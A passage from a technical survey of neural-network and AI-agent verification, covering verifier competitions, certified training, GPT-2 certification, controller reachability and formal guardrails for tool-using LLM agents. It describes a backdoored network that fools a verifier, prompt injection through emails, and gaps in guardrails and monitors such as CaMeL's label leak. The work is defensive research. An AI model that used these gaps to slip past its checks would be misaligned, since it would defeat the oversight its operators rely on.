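2. If the attack fails, the verifier works backwards from the output and replaces each undecided neuron with a straight line above or below it. This yields a bound that depends only on the input.
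3. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bound as tight as possible.
4. If the bound is still too weak, it splits an undecided neuron into its two cases, or cuts the input region in two, and computes new bounds for each half.
5. It discards every branch in which the bound proves the specification, and continues until no branches are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The α in the name stands for the slopes. In the example, the verifier can bound b from below by any line αx with α between 0 and 1, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 or α = 1, this gives a maximum of 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = ½, the x terms cancel and the bound drops to 0.5. The tool finds good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training finds good weights. The β stands for extra terms in the bound that account for what is known after a split, such as "this neuron's sum is positive".

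All of these steps run well on graphics processors, which can bound many branches at once. For small networks, the tool can also pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser.

Results from the 2026 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, give a rough idea of how much the later steps contribute. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, that runs an attack, computes linear bounds, adjusts the slopes and then stops. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 46%, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%. Most of the difference was in proofs, which are harder to obtain than counterexamples. SuperSimple proved 544 specifications and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

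The verifier Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 tasks, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Network verification became a practical field with Reluplex, which Guy Katz and four colleagues published in 2017. Reluplex extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLU neurons, splitting a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. Katz and his colleagues reported that it could verify networks ten times as large as earlier methods could.

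They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. A typical specification covers a wide range of situations, such as all those in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. Three tools did so again in 2026, and α,β-CROWN typically needed about two seconds per network for the first specification.

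The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on other parts of the 2026 main track. Where the organisers gave only a total time for a group of tasks, the time limit shown is the average per task.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Region checked | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Whole state space | About 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Wide ranges of situations | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
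| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Every input from −2 to 2 | About 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Each pixel value changes by up to 1–15 levels | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one picture | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
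| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small changes to one picture | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every task on VGG-16, an image classifier, but only 62% of those on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. One reason is that many VGG-16 tasks change only a few pixels, so most neurons stay in one of their two cases. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters, but most of those are zero, and the networks have only two inputs to divide into smaller regions.

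All 36 solved traffic-sign tasks were counterexamples, so no tool proved any traffic-sign specification. These networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1, which lets them run with little computation but creates abrupt jumps that straight lines approximate poorly.

α,β-CROWN also made progress on the CIFAR-100 networks, solving 64.5% of the tasks in 2025 and 80% in 2026 with the same 100-second limit. The comparison is approximate because the pictures seem to have changed, judging by the numbers of counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these tasks, left out pictures that simple bounds could settle, so neither figure is the share of ordinary pictures that a tool can verify.

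### Large networks on tiny regions

A small network checked on its whole input space has a much stronger guarantee than a large one checked around a few pictures. Each safety certificate in the table comes with a proof or a counterexample that accounts for every state of the controlled system. For an image classifier, each proof covers only one picture and its close neighbours.

A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so about 10⁷³⁹⁸ pictures are possible. If each value may go up or down by one level, a proof of robustness around one photograph covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, pictures, which is too many to test. They are still only about one part in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible pictures, and proving robustness around a million more photographs would hardly change that fraction.

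Regions with a physical meaning can be tiny too. In the competition's MetaRoom tasks, networks must recognise objects in a room while the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 tasks, for networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But the example movements that Ladner and colleagues give are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, much less than a warehouse robot moves between one picture and the next.

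### Training networks that are easier to verify

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes a function as well as on the function itself. The function in the two-neuron example is y = 0. A network that outputs 0 without using any neurons computes the same function, and interval bounds for it are exact. The competition benchmark ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them to have more undecided neurons while computing the same outputs.

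Certified training tries to produce the easy kind of network from the start. Ordinary training minimises a loss that measures mistakes on the training pictures. The method behind the competition's certified networks, MTL-IBP, instead minimises a mixture

L = (1 − λ) · L_attack + λ · L_interval.

The first loss measures mistakes on pictures that an attack program has altered. The second measures the worst mistake that interval bounds can't rule out. A larger λ makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate, because training must also remove errors that the bounds allow but the network could never make.

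In theory this sacrifice is avoidable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theorems showing that networks can approximate a function closely and still have precise interval bounds, but it warns that building such a network is likely to take exponential effort.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer stays the same throughout the region. Kaulen trained six networks with recent methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture:

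| Pictures and largest change per value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

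The best ordinary networks classify more than 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so a guarantee against even small changes greatly reduces accuracy. CIFAR-10 has only ten kinds of object, and a change of 8/255 is barely visible.

The first two rows also give direct evidence about scale. The wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy, and the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its pictures. If all the pictures that timed out were robust, robust accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though the verifier couldn't prove it. Across all six networks, the 2,994 unfinished checks took almost 35 days of computation.

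### Rounding errors and false proofs

Most network verifiers model exact real arithmetic, but computers round. The 32-bit floating-point format can't represent 16,777,217, so a computer using this format evaluates (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 as 0. A network with large enough weights can therefore behave differently from its mathematical description. The verifier's own calculations may also contain rounding errors.

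In 2021 Dániel Zombori and four colleagues exploited this to build a network with a hidden backdoor that a supposedly complete verifier missed. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard attacked networks that were not built to deceive a verifier. They adjusted the brightness of pictures until the verifier could only just certify them, then found altered versions inside the certified regions that the real networks misclassified.

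The competition ran into the same problem in 2025. The organisers found counterexamples that broke the specification on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. In 2026 they required the input of every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output missed the specification's boundary by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. One entrant, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its bounds, but not when it runs on a graphics processor.

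False proofs are also hard to detect. The hardware model-checking competition requires a certificate for every single-bit safety proof, but VNN-COMP has no such rule, and Ladner and colleagues describe one as a longer-term goal. Without certificates, the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or someone knows the answer in advance. One set of tasks, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its creators planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer on these tasks.

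The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This was surprising because ACT did much worse than α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 networks, and the organisers counted ten incorrect results against it elsewhere. ACT's transformer proofs may be right, but these tasks had little chance of exposing a false proof because their creators had already removed pictures for which an attack succeeded. The creators warn that the tasks may not reveal unsound verifiers.

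### Language models

Transformers are harder to bound than networks made only of ReLU neurons. An attention layer multiplies input-dependent values together, so fixing whether each ReLU neuron is active or inactive no longer makes the network linear. The layer then turns the results into nonnegative attention weights that add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately doesn't account for their fixed sum, which can make its bounds looser.

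Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three words. Suppose the first word's attention weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two words to tie at 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1. Since the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the first word always receives the most attention.

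A different approach bases the proof on an explanation of how the network works. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues published *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained tiny transformers, with one attention layer, to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can calculate the exact accuracy by trying them all. The researchers looked for shorter proofs of a lower bound on accuracy. The networks mostly attend to the largest number and copy it to the output, so a proof can examine how much more attention they give one number than another without running every combination.

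They compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but a more faithful explanation of the network made the bounds tighter. The main obstacle was noise, because a trained network deviates from the explanation in many small ways and a proof has to assume that these deviations could all add up in the worst way, just as the interval bounds did for the two neurons. Members of the same group later found a compact treatment of the ReLU layer in a small transformer that adds numbers and takes the remainder. These networks have one layer and perform simple tasks, so whether the method can work on larger models depends on whether researchers can explain them well enough.

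*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extends the idea to a language model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) by changing the model. The researchers replaced one mechanism, which they call a quote circuit, with a short symbolic program and adjusted the rest of the model around it. They then verified that the circuit matches the program on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, and verified its robustness to small internal changes. They state that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

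Zhang and colleagues did work with the original, certifying which next word the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, predicts when its input changes slightly. They know of no earlier end-to-end verification at this size. They also certified attention patterns in individual heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Earlier research had given two heads in the first layer the same label because both react to repeated names. When 60 prompts were changed very slightly, the verifier certified one head's behaviour on all 60 but the other's on only one prompt. On a model with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed to break 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

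One large limitation of these certificates is that their bounds across several layers aren't fully proved. The method estimates one error term from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks found no violation in 450 trials, but that doesn't prove the bounds hold. The method also has a fully proved alternative, which gives looser bounds.

The other limitation is the small size of the region each certificate covers. Words enter the model as lists of numbers, and the changes were only 3–7% as large as the smallest change that turns one word into another. Each certificate therefore covers only one text, even though the region contains infinitely many lists of numbers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

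The competition's main text benchmark covers real variations in wording, but verification covers only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that detects, for example, medical questions. The classifier's input is a list of numbers that a separate, unverified language model produces from each sentence. Each region is a box around the numbers for a sentence and several rewordings of it. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, and in 662 of them the classifier failed somewhere in the box, although its developers had trained it to resist attacks.

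The leading American laboratories don't publish the sizes of their models, but Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. It uses 32 billion of them for each token, which is still about 260 times GPT-2's total. These ratios understate how far verification has to scale, because the certificates cover so little of GPT-2's behaviour.

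### Guarantees weaker than proof

Researchers can reach larger networks if they accept a guarantee that is probably true, or true on average. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to do this with randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, then no change shorter than

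R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, and R is the ordinary straight-line distance between two pictures, treated as lists of numbers between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

The method uses only the network's outputs, so neurons don't have to be split and the network's size affects only the running time. It worked on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, where 49% of test pictures had a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the robot must run its network thousands of times for each picture. The estimate of p can also be wrong, with a small probability set by the user. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, moves each value by only a third of one brightness level.

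Conformal prediction makes even fewer assumptions about the network. Suppose an engineer measures the network's error on 99 randomly chosen pictures. If the next picture is drawn at random from the same source, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new error exceeds all the others is at most 1%. This works for a network of any size. However, the guarantee no longer holds if an attacker chooses the pictures or the lighting in the warehouse changes. It also permits rare failures, so a network that processes a million pictures a day could still fail on an average of 100 of them daily under a 99.99% guarantee.

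In the 2025 competition, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 specifications as verified. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's results conflicted with these counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues gave NNV full marks under their strict scoring rule, but counted 19 of its results as wrong when they allowed for small rounding differences. They don't say which method NNV used on these tasks, though its conformal method for large networks seems likely.

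SobolBox samples inputs and looks for the most extreme outputs. That year it reported 795 of the 1,080 text specifications as verified, although at most 433 were true. It did much better on networks with two to five inputs, where a sample can cover the input region densely.

Heuristic arguments are a more ambitious substitute. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed them in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The idea is to estimate how a network behaves by assuming that quantities are unrelated, then revise the estimate each time someone points out a connection. In the two-neuron example, let x be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If a and b were independent, y would exceed 0.25 about 26% of the time. Once someone points out that a and b are always equal, the estimate drops to zero, which is correct.

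Compact proofs were limited mainly by having to rule out the worst combination of small errors. A heuristic argument doesn't have to do this, but it isn't sound. An estimate of one failure in a billion could be badly wrong if nobody has noticed an important connection, and a tampered network might contain one that is very hard to notice. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested related methods in 2024 by estimating how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity beat plain random sampling, but searching for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces, did better still.

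## Proofs about whole agents

A network on its own turns one input into one output. A robot's network runs many times a second, and each output moves the robot, which changes the next input. Closed-loop verification covers the controller together with the physical system it steers, over a period of time.

### Neural controllers of physical systems

The usual method calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in, and moves this set forward in time:

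1. The tool starts with the set of all allowed starting states.
2. It bounds the network's outputs over the whole set, using the same bound propagation as for networks on their own.
3. From the equations of motion, it calculates a set that contains every state the system can reach before the network runs again.
4. It checks this set against the specification, then goes back to step 2 with the new set, until the time span is over.

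The method is sound because each set contains every real possibility, but the sets usually contain some impossible states too. The tool can't separate these from the real ones, so it carries them into the next round, where they lead to more impossible states.

Suppose a robot is at position x, within one metre of a charging point at 0. Every half second, the controller sets the robot's velocity to −x metres per second. The next position is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so after ten rounds the robot is within a millimetre of the charging point. A tool that uses plain intervals doesn't track the connection between position and velocity. It records only that both are between −1 and 1, so it includes the impossible case of a robot at 1 moving away at 1 metre per second, and its interval for the next position is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten rounds the interval reaches almost 58 metres in each direction.

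Real tools keep most of that connection. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, describes the motion with polynomials and the network with linear bounds, and combines the two symbolically. Some error remains because straight lines don't fit a curved function exactly. As the set grows, the lines fit worse, so the error can grow faster with every round.

ARCH-COMP, an annual contest, has a category for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, did on 12 benchmarks. No controller had more than about a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. These are some of the tasks:

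| Task | Neurons | Time covered | Network runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 100 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it |
| Steer a simple vehicle to a target | 500 | 10 s | 50 | Three tools proved it |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 192 | 5 s | 50 | Two proved it, one failed |
| Drive round an obstacle, ordinary training | 128 | 6 s | 30 | Two proved it, one failed |
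| Drive round an obstacle, robust training | 128 | 6 s | 30 | All four tools proved it |
| Dock a spacecraft at a safe speed | 512 | 40 s | 40 | Two tried and failed |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Under 1,000 | 10 s | 500 | One proved it for a smaller starting range, one failed |

The benchmarks make up 23 tasks, counting variants. Together, the tools proved 14 and found violations in seven, leaving only the spacecraft and the pole unresolved. Sasaki and colleagues think the pole is hard because the network runs so often, and the spacecraft because its speed limit is nonlinear.

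The proofs cover narrow situations. In the braking task, each car's starting speed varies by less than 1%. Eight of the 23 tasks concern an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where a pilot may respond to the same advice with any of several accelerations. The tools used a fixed rule for choosing one, so their proofs don't cover every permitted response.

Proofs quickly get harder as the starting range widens. CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor in 58 minutes by splitting its starting range into 1,024 pieces, although CORA needed only 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of its volume. For the pole, CORA's proof covers 40% of the width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the volume.

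Training can also make controllers faster to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary obstacle-avoiding controller and two seconds to verify the one its developers had trained to be robust. Small modelling choices can change the result. Three tools proved that a controller keeps a pendulum within its limits when the network runs every 0.05 seconds, but the same controller fails in immrax, which treats the network as running continuously.

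Progress has slowed on these benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* covered three tools and 10 benchmarks. A year later, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) covered five tools and 12 benchmarks, and reported speed-ups of up to tenfold. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reported slight gains. In 2026, with tasks and hardware unchanged, the returning tools settled essentially the same tasks as before, though JuliaReach cut the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14. Because 21 of the 23 tasks are settled, the contest can't show how much larger a controller these tools could handle.

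### Certificates for unlimited time

A barrier certificate avoids moving a set through time. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for the next state s′.

The states where B is at most 0 form an invariant, so the system never becomes unsafe, however long it runs. A Lyapunov function V instead proves progress toward a target. V is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step until the system reaches the target.

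B(x) = x² − 1 proves that the charging robot never moves more than a metre from the charging point. V(x) = x² proves that it approaches the point, because each step divides x² by four. These one-line arguments cover unlimited time, while the interval method could no longer locate the robot by the tenth round.

For harder systems, engineers train a second network to serve as B or V. As in neural model checking, the network learns from samples, and a verifier then checks the result. Engineers add any violations the verifier finds to the training data.

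That check has to cover every state in the region, so its difficulty depends heavily on the number of dimensions. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 certificate tasks in the 2026 network-verification contest, each with only two to six inputs. Dividing the range of each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables into ten parts would give a trillion boxes to check, though good bounds can settle many boxes at once. If training finds no certificate, the controller may still be safe. Both methods rely on the equations of motion, so neither covers a robot whose worn wheels slip more than the equations allow.

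### What groups of agents know and can achieve

When several robots share a warehouse, engineers may also want to verify what each robot knows and what the robots can achieve together. *MCMAS*, by Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, describes a model checker for both. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the agent as the current one. A robot that sees only neighbouring cells therefore knows that a distant cell is empty only if that cell is empty in every reachable state where the robot would have the same view. The checker can work this out from the set of reachable states.

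Questions about strategies can take much longer to check. Checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time in the size of the model if every agent sees the whole state and the model lists every state. ATL\* extends ATL to combine conditions, as in "robots 1 and 2 can ensure that every order ships, provided that robot 3 keeps moving". In the worst case, checking an ATL\* formula takes doubly exponential time. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first dedicated tool for full ATL\*. The tool uses decision diagrams and was faster than earlier tools that could handle the same questions indirectly.

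Verifying what agents can achieve is undecidable in general when they see only part of the state and remember everything. Some tools therefore check only memoryless strategies, in which an agent's action depends only on what it currently sees. There are finitely many such strategies, but a robot with 100 possible views and five possible actions still has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, of them. For models with short descriptions, *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) proves that this restricted problem is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm.

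It is hard to say how many agents these tools can handle, because developers often test them on their own models. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) describes a tool that looks only for simple strategies. Its developers varied the numbers of states and agents across a thousand tests, but had no real benchmark for comparing its speed with other tools'. State explosion also limits these tools, as it does other model checkers.

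### Proofs for any number of agents

If the agents are identical, a proof can sometimes cover groups of every size. Suppose each robot is idle, loading or moving, and the property depends only on how many robots are in each condition. A thousand robots can be in 3¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁷) combinations of conditions, but there are only 501,501 possible sets of counts. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) explains that describing a system by such counts makes many questions decidable even when the number of agents has no limit.

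Another approach is to find a cutoff, a group size such that if the property holds at that size, it also holds for every larger group. Engineers then only have to check groups up to that size. For deadlock in the one-way loop, a cutoff of three robots would be too small. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) uses cutoffs to prove properties about time and knowledge for any number of agents, but notes that a cutoff may not exist. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) points out that verifying a system for every number of participants can be easier than verifying it for a known number.

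*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses solvers to check rules such as "no two agents are ever in the restricted area". One of its examples is an attacking swarm with an unknown number of robots. In *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, Imperial College's SAIL offers tools, which it describes as experimental, for groups of unlimited size and for groups that agents can join or leave.

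All these methods need agents with short descriptions. A thousand copies of a language model start out identical, but after each has read different messages, almost every copy is in a different state, so counting the copies in each state saves almost no work.

### Language-model agents with tools

Nobody can calculate useful bounds on what a model with billions of parameters will do for every text it might read. Most recent work therefore leaves the model unverified and assumes it may output anything. The proofs cover the ordinary program around the model, which passes its requests to tools such as a payment system.

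*AgentSpec* (2025) lets users write rules for this program, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can ask the user to confirm any payment above a certain amount. Another tool, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is still generating its request. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that Agent-C prevented every violation in the paper's tests.

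*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves that the checking program is correct. The program examines each tool call before it runs and allows it only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement is met, no ban applies, and none of these checks fails for lack of data. A rule can refer to the past, as in "the agent has looked up this order". The facts come from the company's database and a log of earlier events, so a planted message saying that the customer has agreed has no effect.

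The theorem, checked in Lean, is that the program allows only calls that satisfy the formal policy. It holds for any model, but it assumes that the database facts are accurate and that every call with consequences goes through the checker. Sankar and colleagues used an AI to draft the formal rules from the written policies, and people corrected the drafts. A mistake in this translation would not show up in the proof.

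Tests of LEANGUARD used five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data without LEANGUARD and none with it. Their task completion rate fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with LEANGUARD, a difference small enough to be chance.

On a second benchmark, which tested attacks, the checker reduced success on legitimate tasks much more than on the first. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had permission only to read data, so they failed any task that required a change. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the agents completed about 75% with or without the checker, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

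*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning from single calls to sequences of any length. It argues by induction that if the starting state is safe and a solver checks every action, then every later state is safe, even if the model is hostile. But the check it describes tests whether the current state, the action and the safety rules can all be true together, which is enough only if the state and action fully determine the result. For example, if the solver has no information about who owns an account, a payment to it can pass the check under the rule "pay only suppliers" even if the owner isn't a supplier. A sound check would have to show that no possible result breaks the rule.

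### Verifying a plan before acting

A verifier that checks each tool call separately may allow a step that leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish its task. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model therefore writes a plan before it uses any tools. The plan is a small program with branches, and the verifier Dafny checks every path through it.

Suppose an airline's policy forbids cancelling a booking if the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The model writes a plan that looks up the booking, checks that it is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. Dafny rejects the plan because one path reaches the cancellation without checking for completed flights. The model then gets a description of the problem and tries again. Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck. Standard procedures such as refunds have their own contracts, so Dafny doesn't have to verify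 them again when a new plan uses them.

The model may still depart from its plan, and Dafny may be unable to verify the whole plan, so Soteria also checks each call as it happens. On 207 tasks with four models, no agent broke a formal rule, while the best alternative methods complied at most 93% of the time. Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. These results concern written policies for specific tools, and people had to check the formal rules by hand.

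*Lean4Agent* also verifies workflows. It specifies conditions that should hold before and after each step, and proves that the steps fit together. According to the 2026 paper, these proofs rely on the stronger assumption that the model carries out its steps as specified. They can expose a badly designed workflow, but they can't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### Tracking where information came from

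Rules about single actions don't stop an agent from following instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. Information-flow control labels each piece of data by its source and passes the labels on to anything computed from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system in which an agent that has read an untrusted email may not take consequential actions, such as sending email to an outside address, while that text is in its context.

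Labels are easy to get wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a leak in CaMeL, a well-known defence of this kind. Suppose a variable called "rich" starts as true, and the program sets it to false if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if that instruction runs. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, so CaMeL lets the program send an email if "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees also depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

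Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that programs written in it keep secret data from affecting public results. If two runs differ only in their secret data, anyone who sees only public data gets the same results with the same probabilities, apart from what they can learn from whether the program finishes. The proof applies directly to the program that calls the model, and it also covers code that the model writes while the agent is running.

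In banking tests, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, which halved CaMeL's score when switched on. The language lets programmers mark untrusted data as trusted where a task requires it, and the protection against planted instructions then depends on those decisions.

### What happens after a refusal

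Blocking an agent's forbidden actions doesn't ensure that it finishes the task. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), safety checks stopped forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative in time. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues note in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) that in most of that study's settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

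The LEANGUARD results are less bleak, but its agents rarely recovered from a refusal either. When told only that a call had not run, they later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the refused actions. Telling them which rule they had broken raised this to 9.1%. Overall success probably stayed high because most tasks didn't depend on a refused action.

Lean can sometimes find a way to correct a refused request. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the request, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. For 88 of them, Lean found a small change and proved that the policy allowed the corrected request, typically in two milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so it isn't known how much they would help.

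Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. Most methods that verified a plan in advance needed a fixed, finite workflow, and checks during execution covered only single steps or short sequences. Soteria, which verifies whole plans, appeared after their search ended in May 2026. It proves only that a plan follows the formal rules, and those rules may not cover everything that could make the plan's outcome harmful.

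### Verifying outputs instead of the agent

Proof checkers can check a proof without trusting its author, and self-proving models extend this idea to other kinds of answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes them as models that show a fixed verifier that their outputs are correct. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier questions the model about each answer when someone uses the model. This works only where a person can write a verifier that recognises a correct answer.

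The main advantage is that verification takes no more work as the agent's model gets larger. In the customer-service tests, the same 583 lines of policy covered models with 0.8 billion and 27 billion parameters. A far larger model using the same tools would need no new proof, but it might be better at finding harmful actions that the policy permits.

Refusing a command is often not enough to keep a physical agent safe, because a moving robot can't simply do nothing. Engineers can add a simple backup controller and verify it together with a monitor. The monitor lets the main controller act only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

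Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second and can speed up or brake by 1 metre per second every second. The monitor checks it every tenth of a second. If the robot speeds up until the next check, it will travel 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second, and will then need 2.205 metres to stop. The monitor therefore lets the main controller speed up only if the nearest obstacle is more than 2.41 metres away. The invariant is that the robot can always stop in time, and its proof doesn't depend on the main controller. For more complicated motion, a barrier certificate can mark out the states from which the backup still works.

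This arrangement can rule out any harm that the monitor can recognise in advance from reliable information and that the backup can prevent. Examples are hitting a shelf, paying an unapproved account, and deleting a file without permission. The proof no longer holds if the information is wrong. If the distance to an obstacle comes from a camera and a neural network, the network becomes part of the trusted base again. The proof must also assume a limit on how suddenly people can appear, because a person who steps out from behind a shelf may be too close for any backup to help.

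A series of actions can do harm even if each one is allowed. A monitor can catch this by checking the agent's history, but only if the history contains the relevant facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the log records as on what the rules can express. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule against sending customer data to strangers if the log doesn't show where a message's contents came from. Monitors that only block actions also can't prevent harm from inaction, such as when an assistant never passes on an urgent warning.

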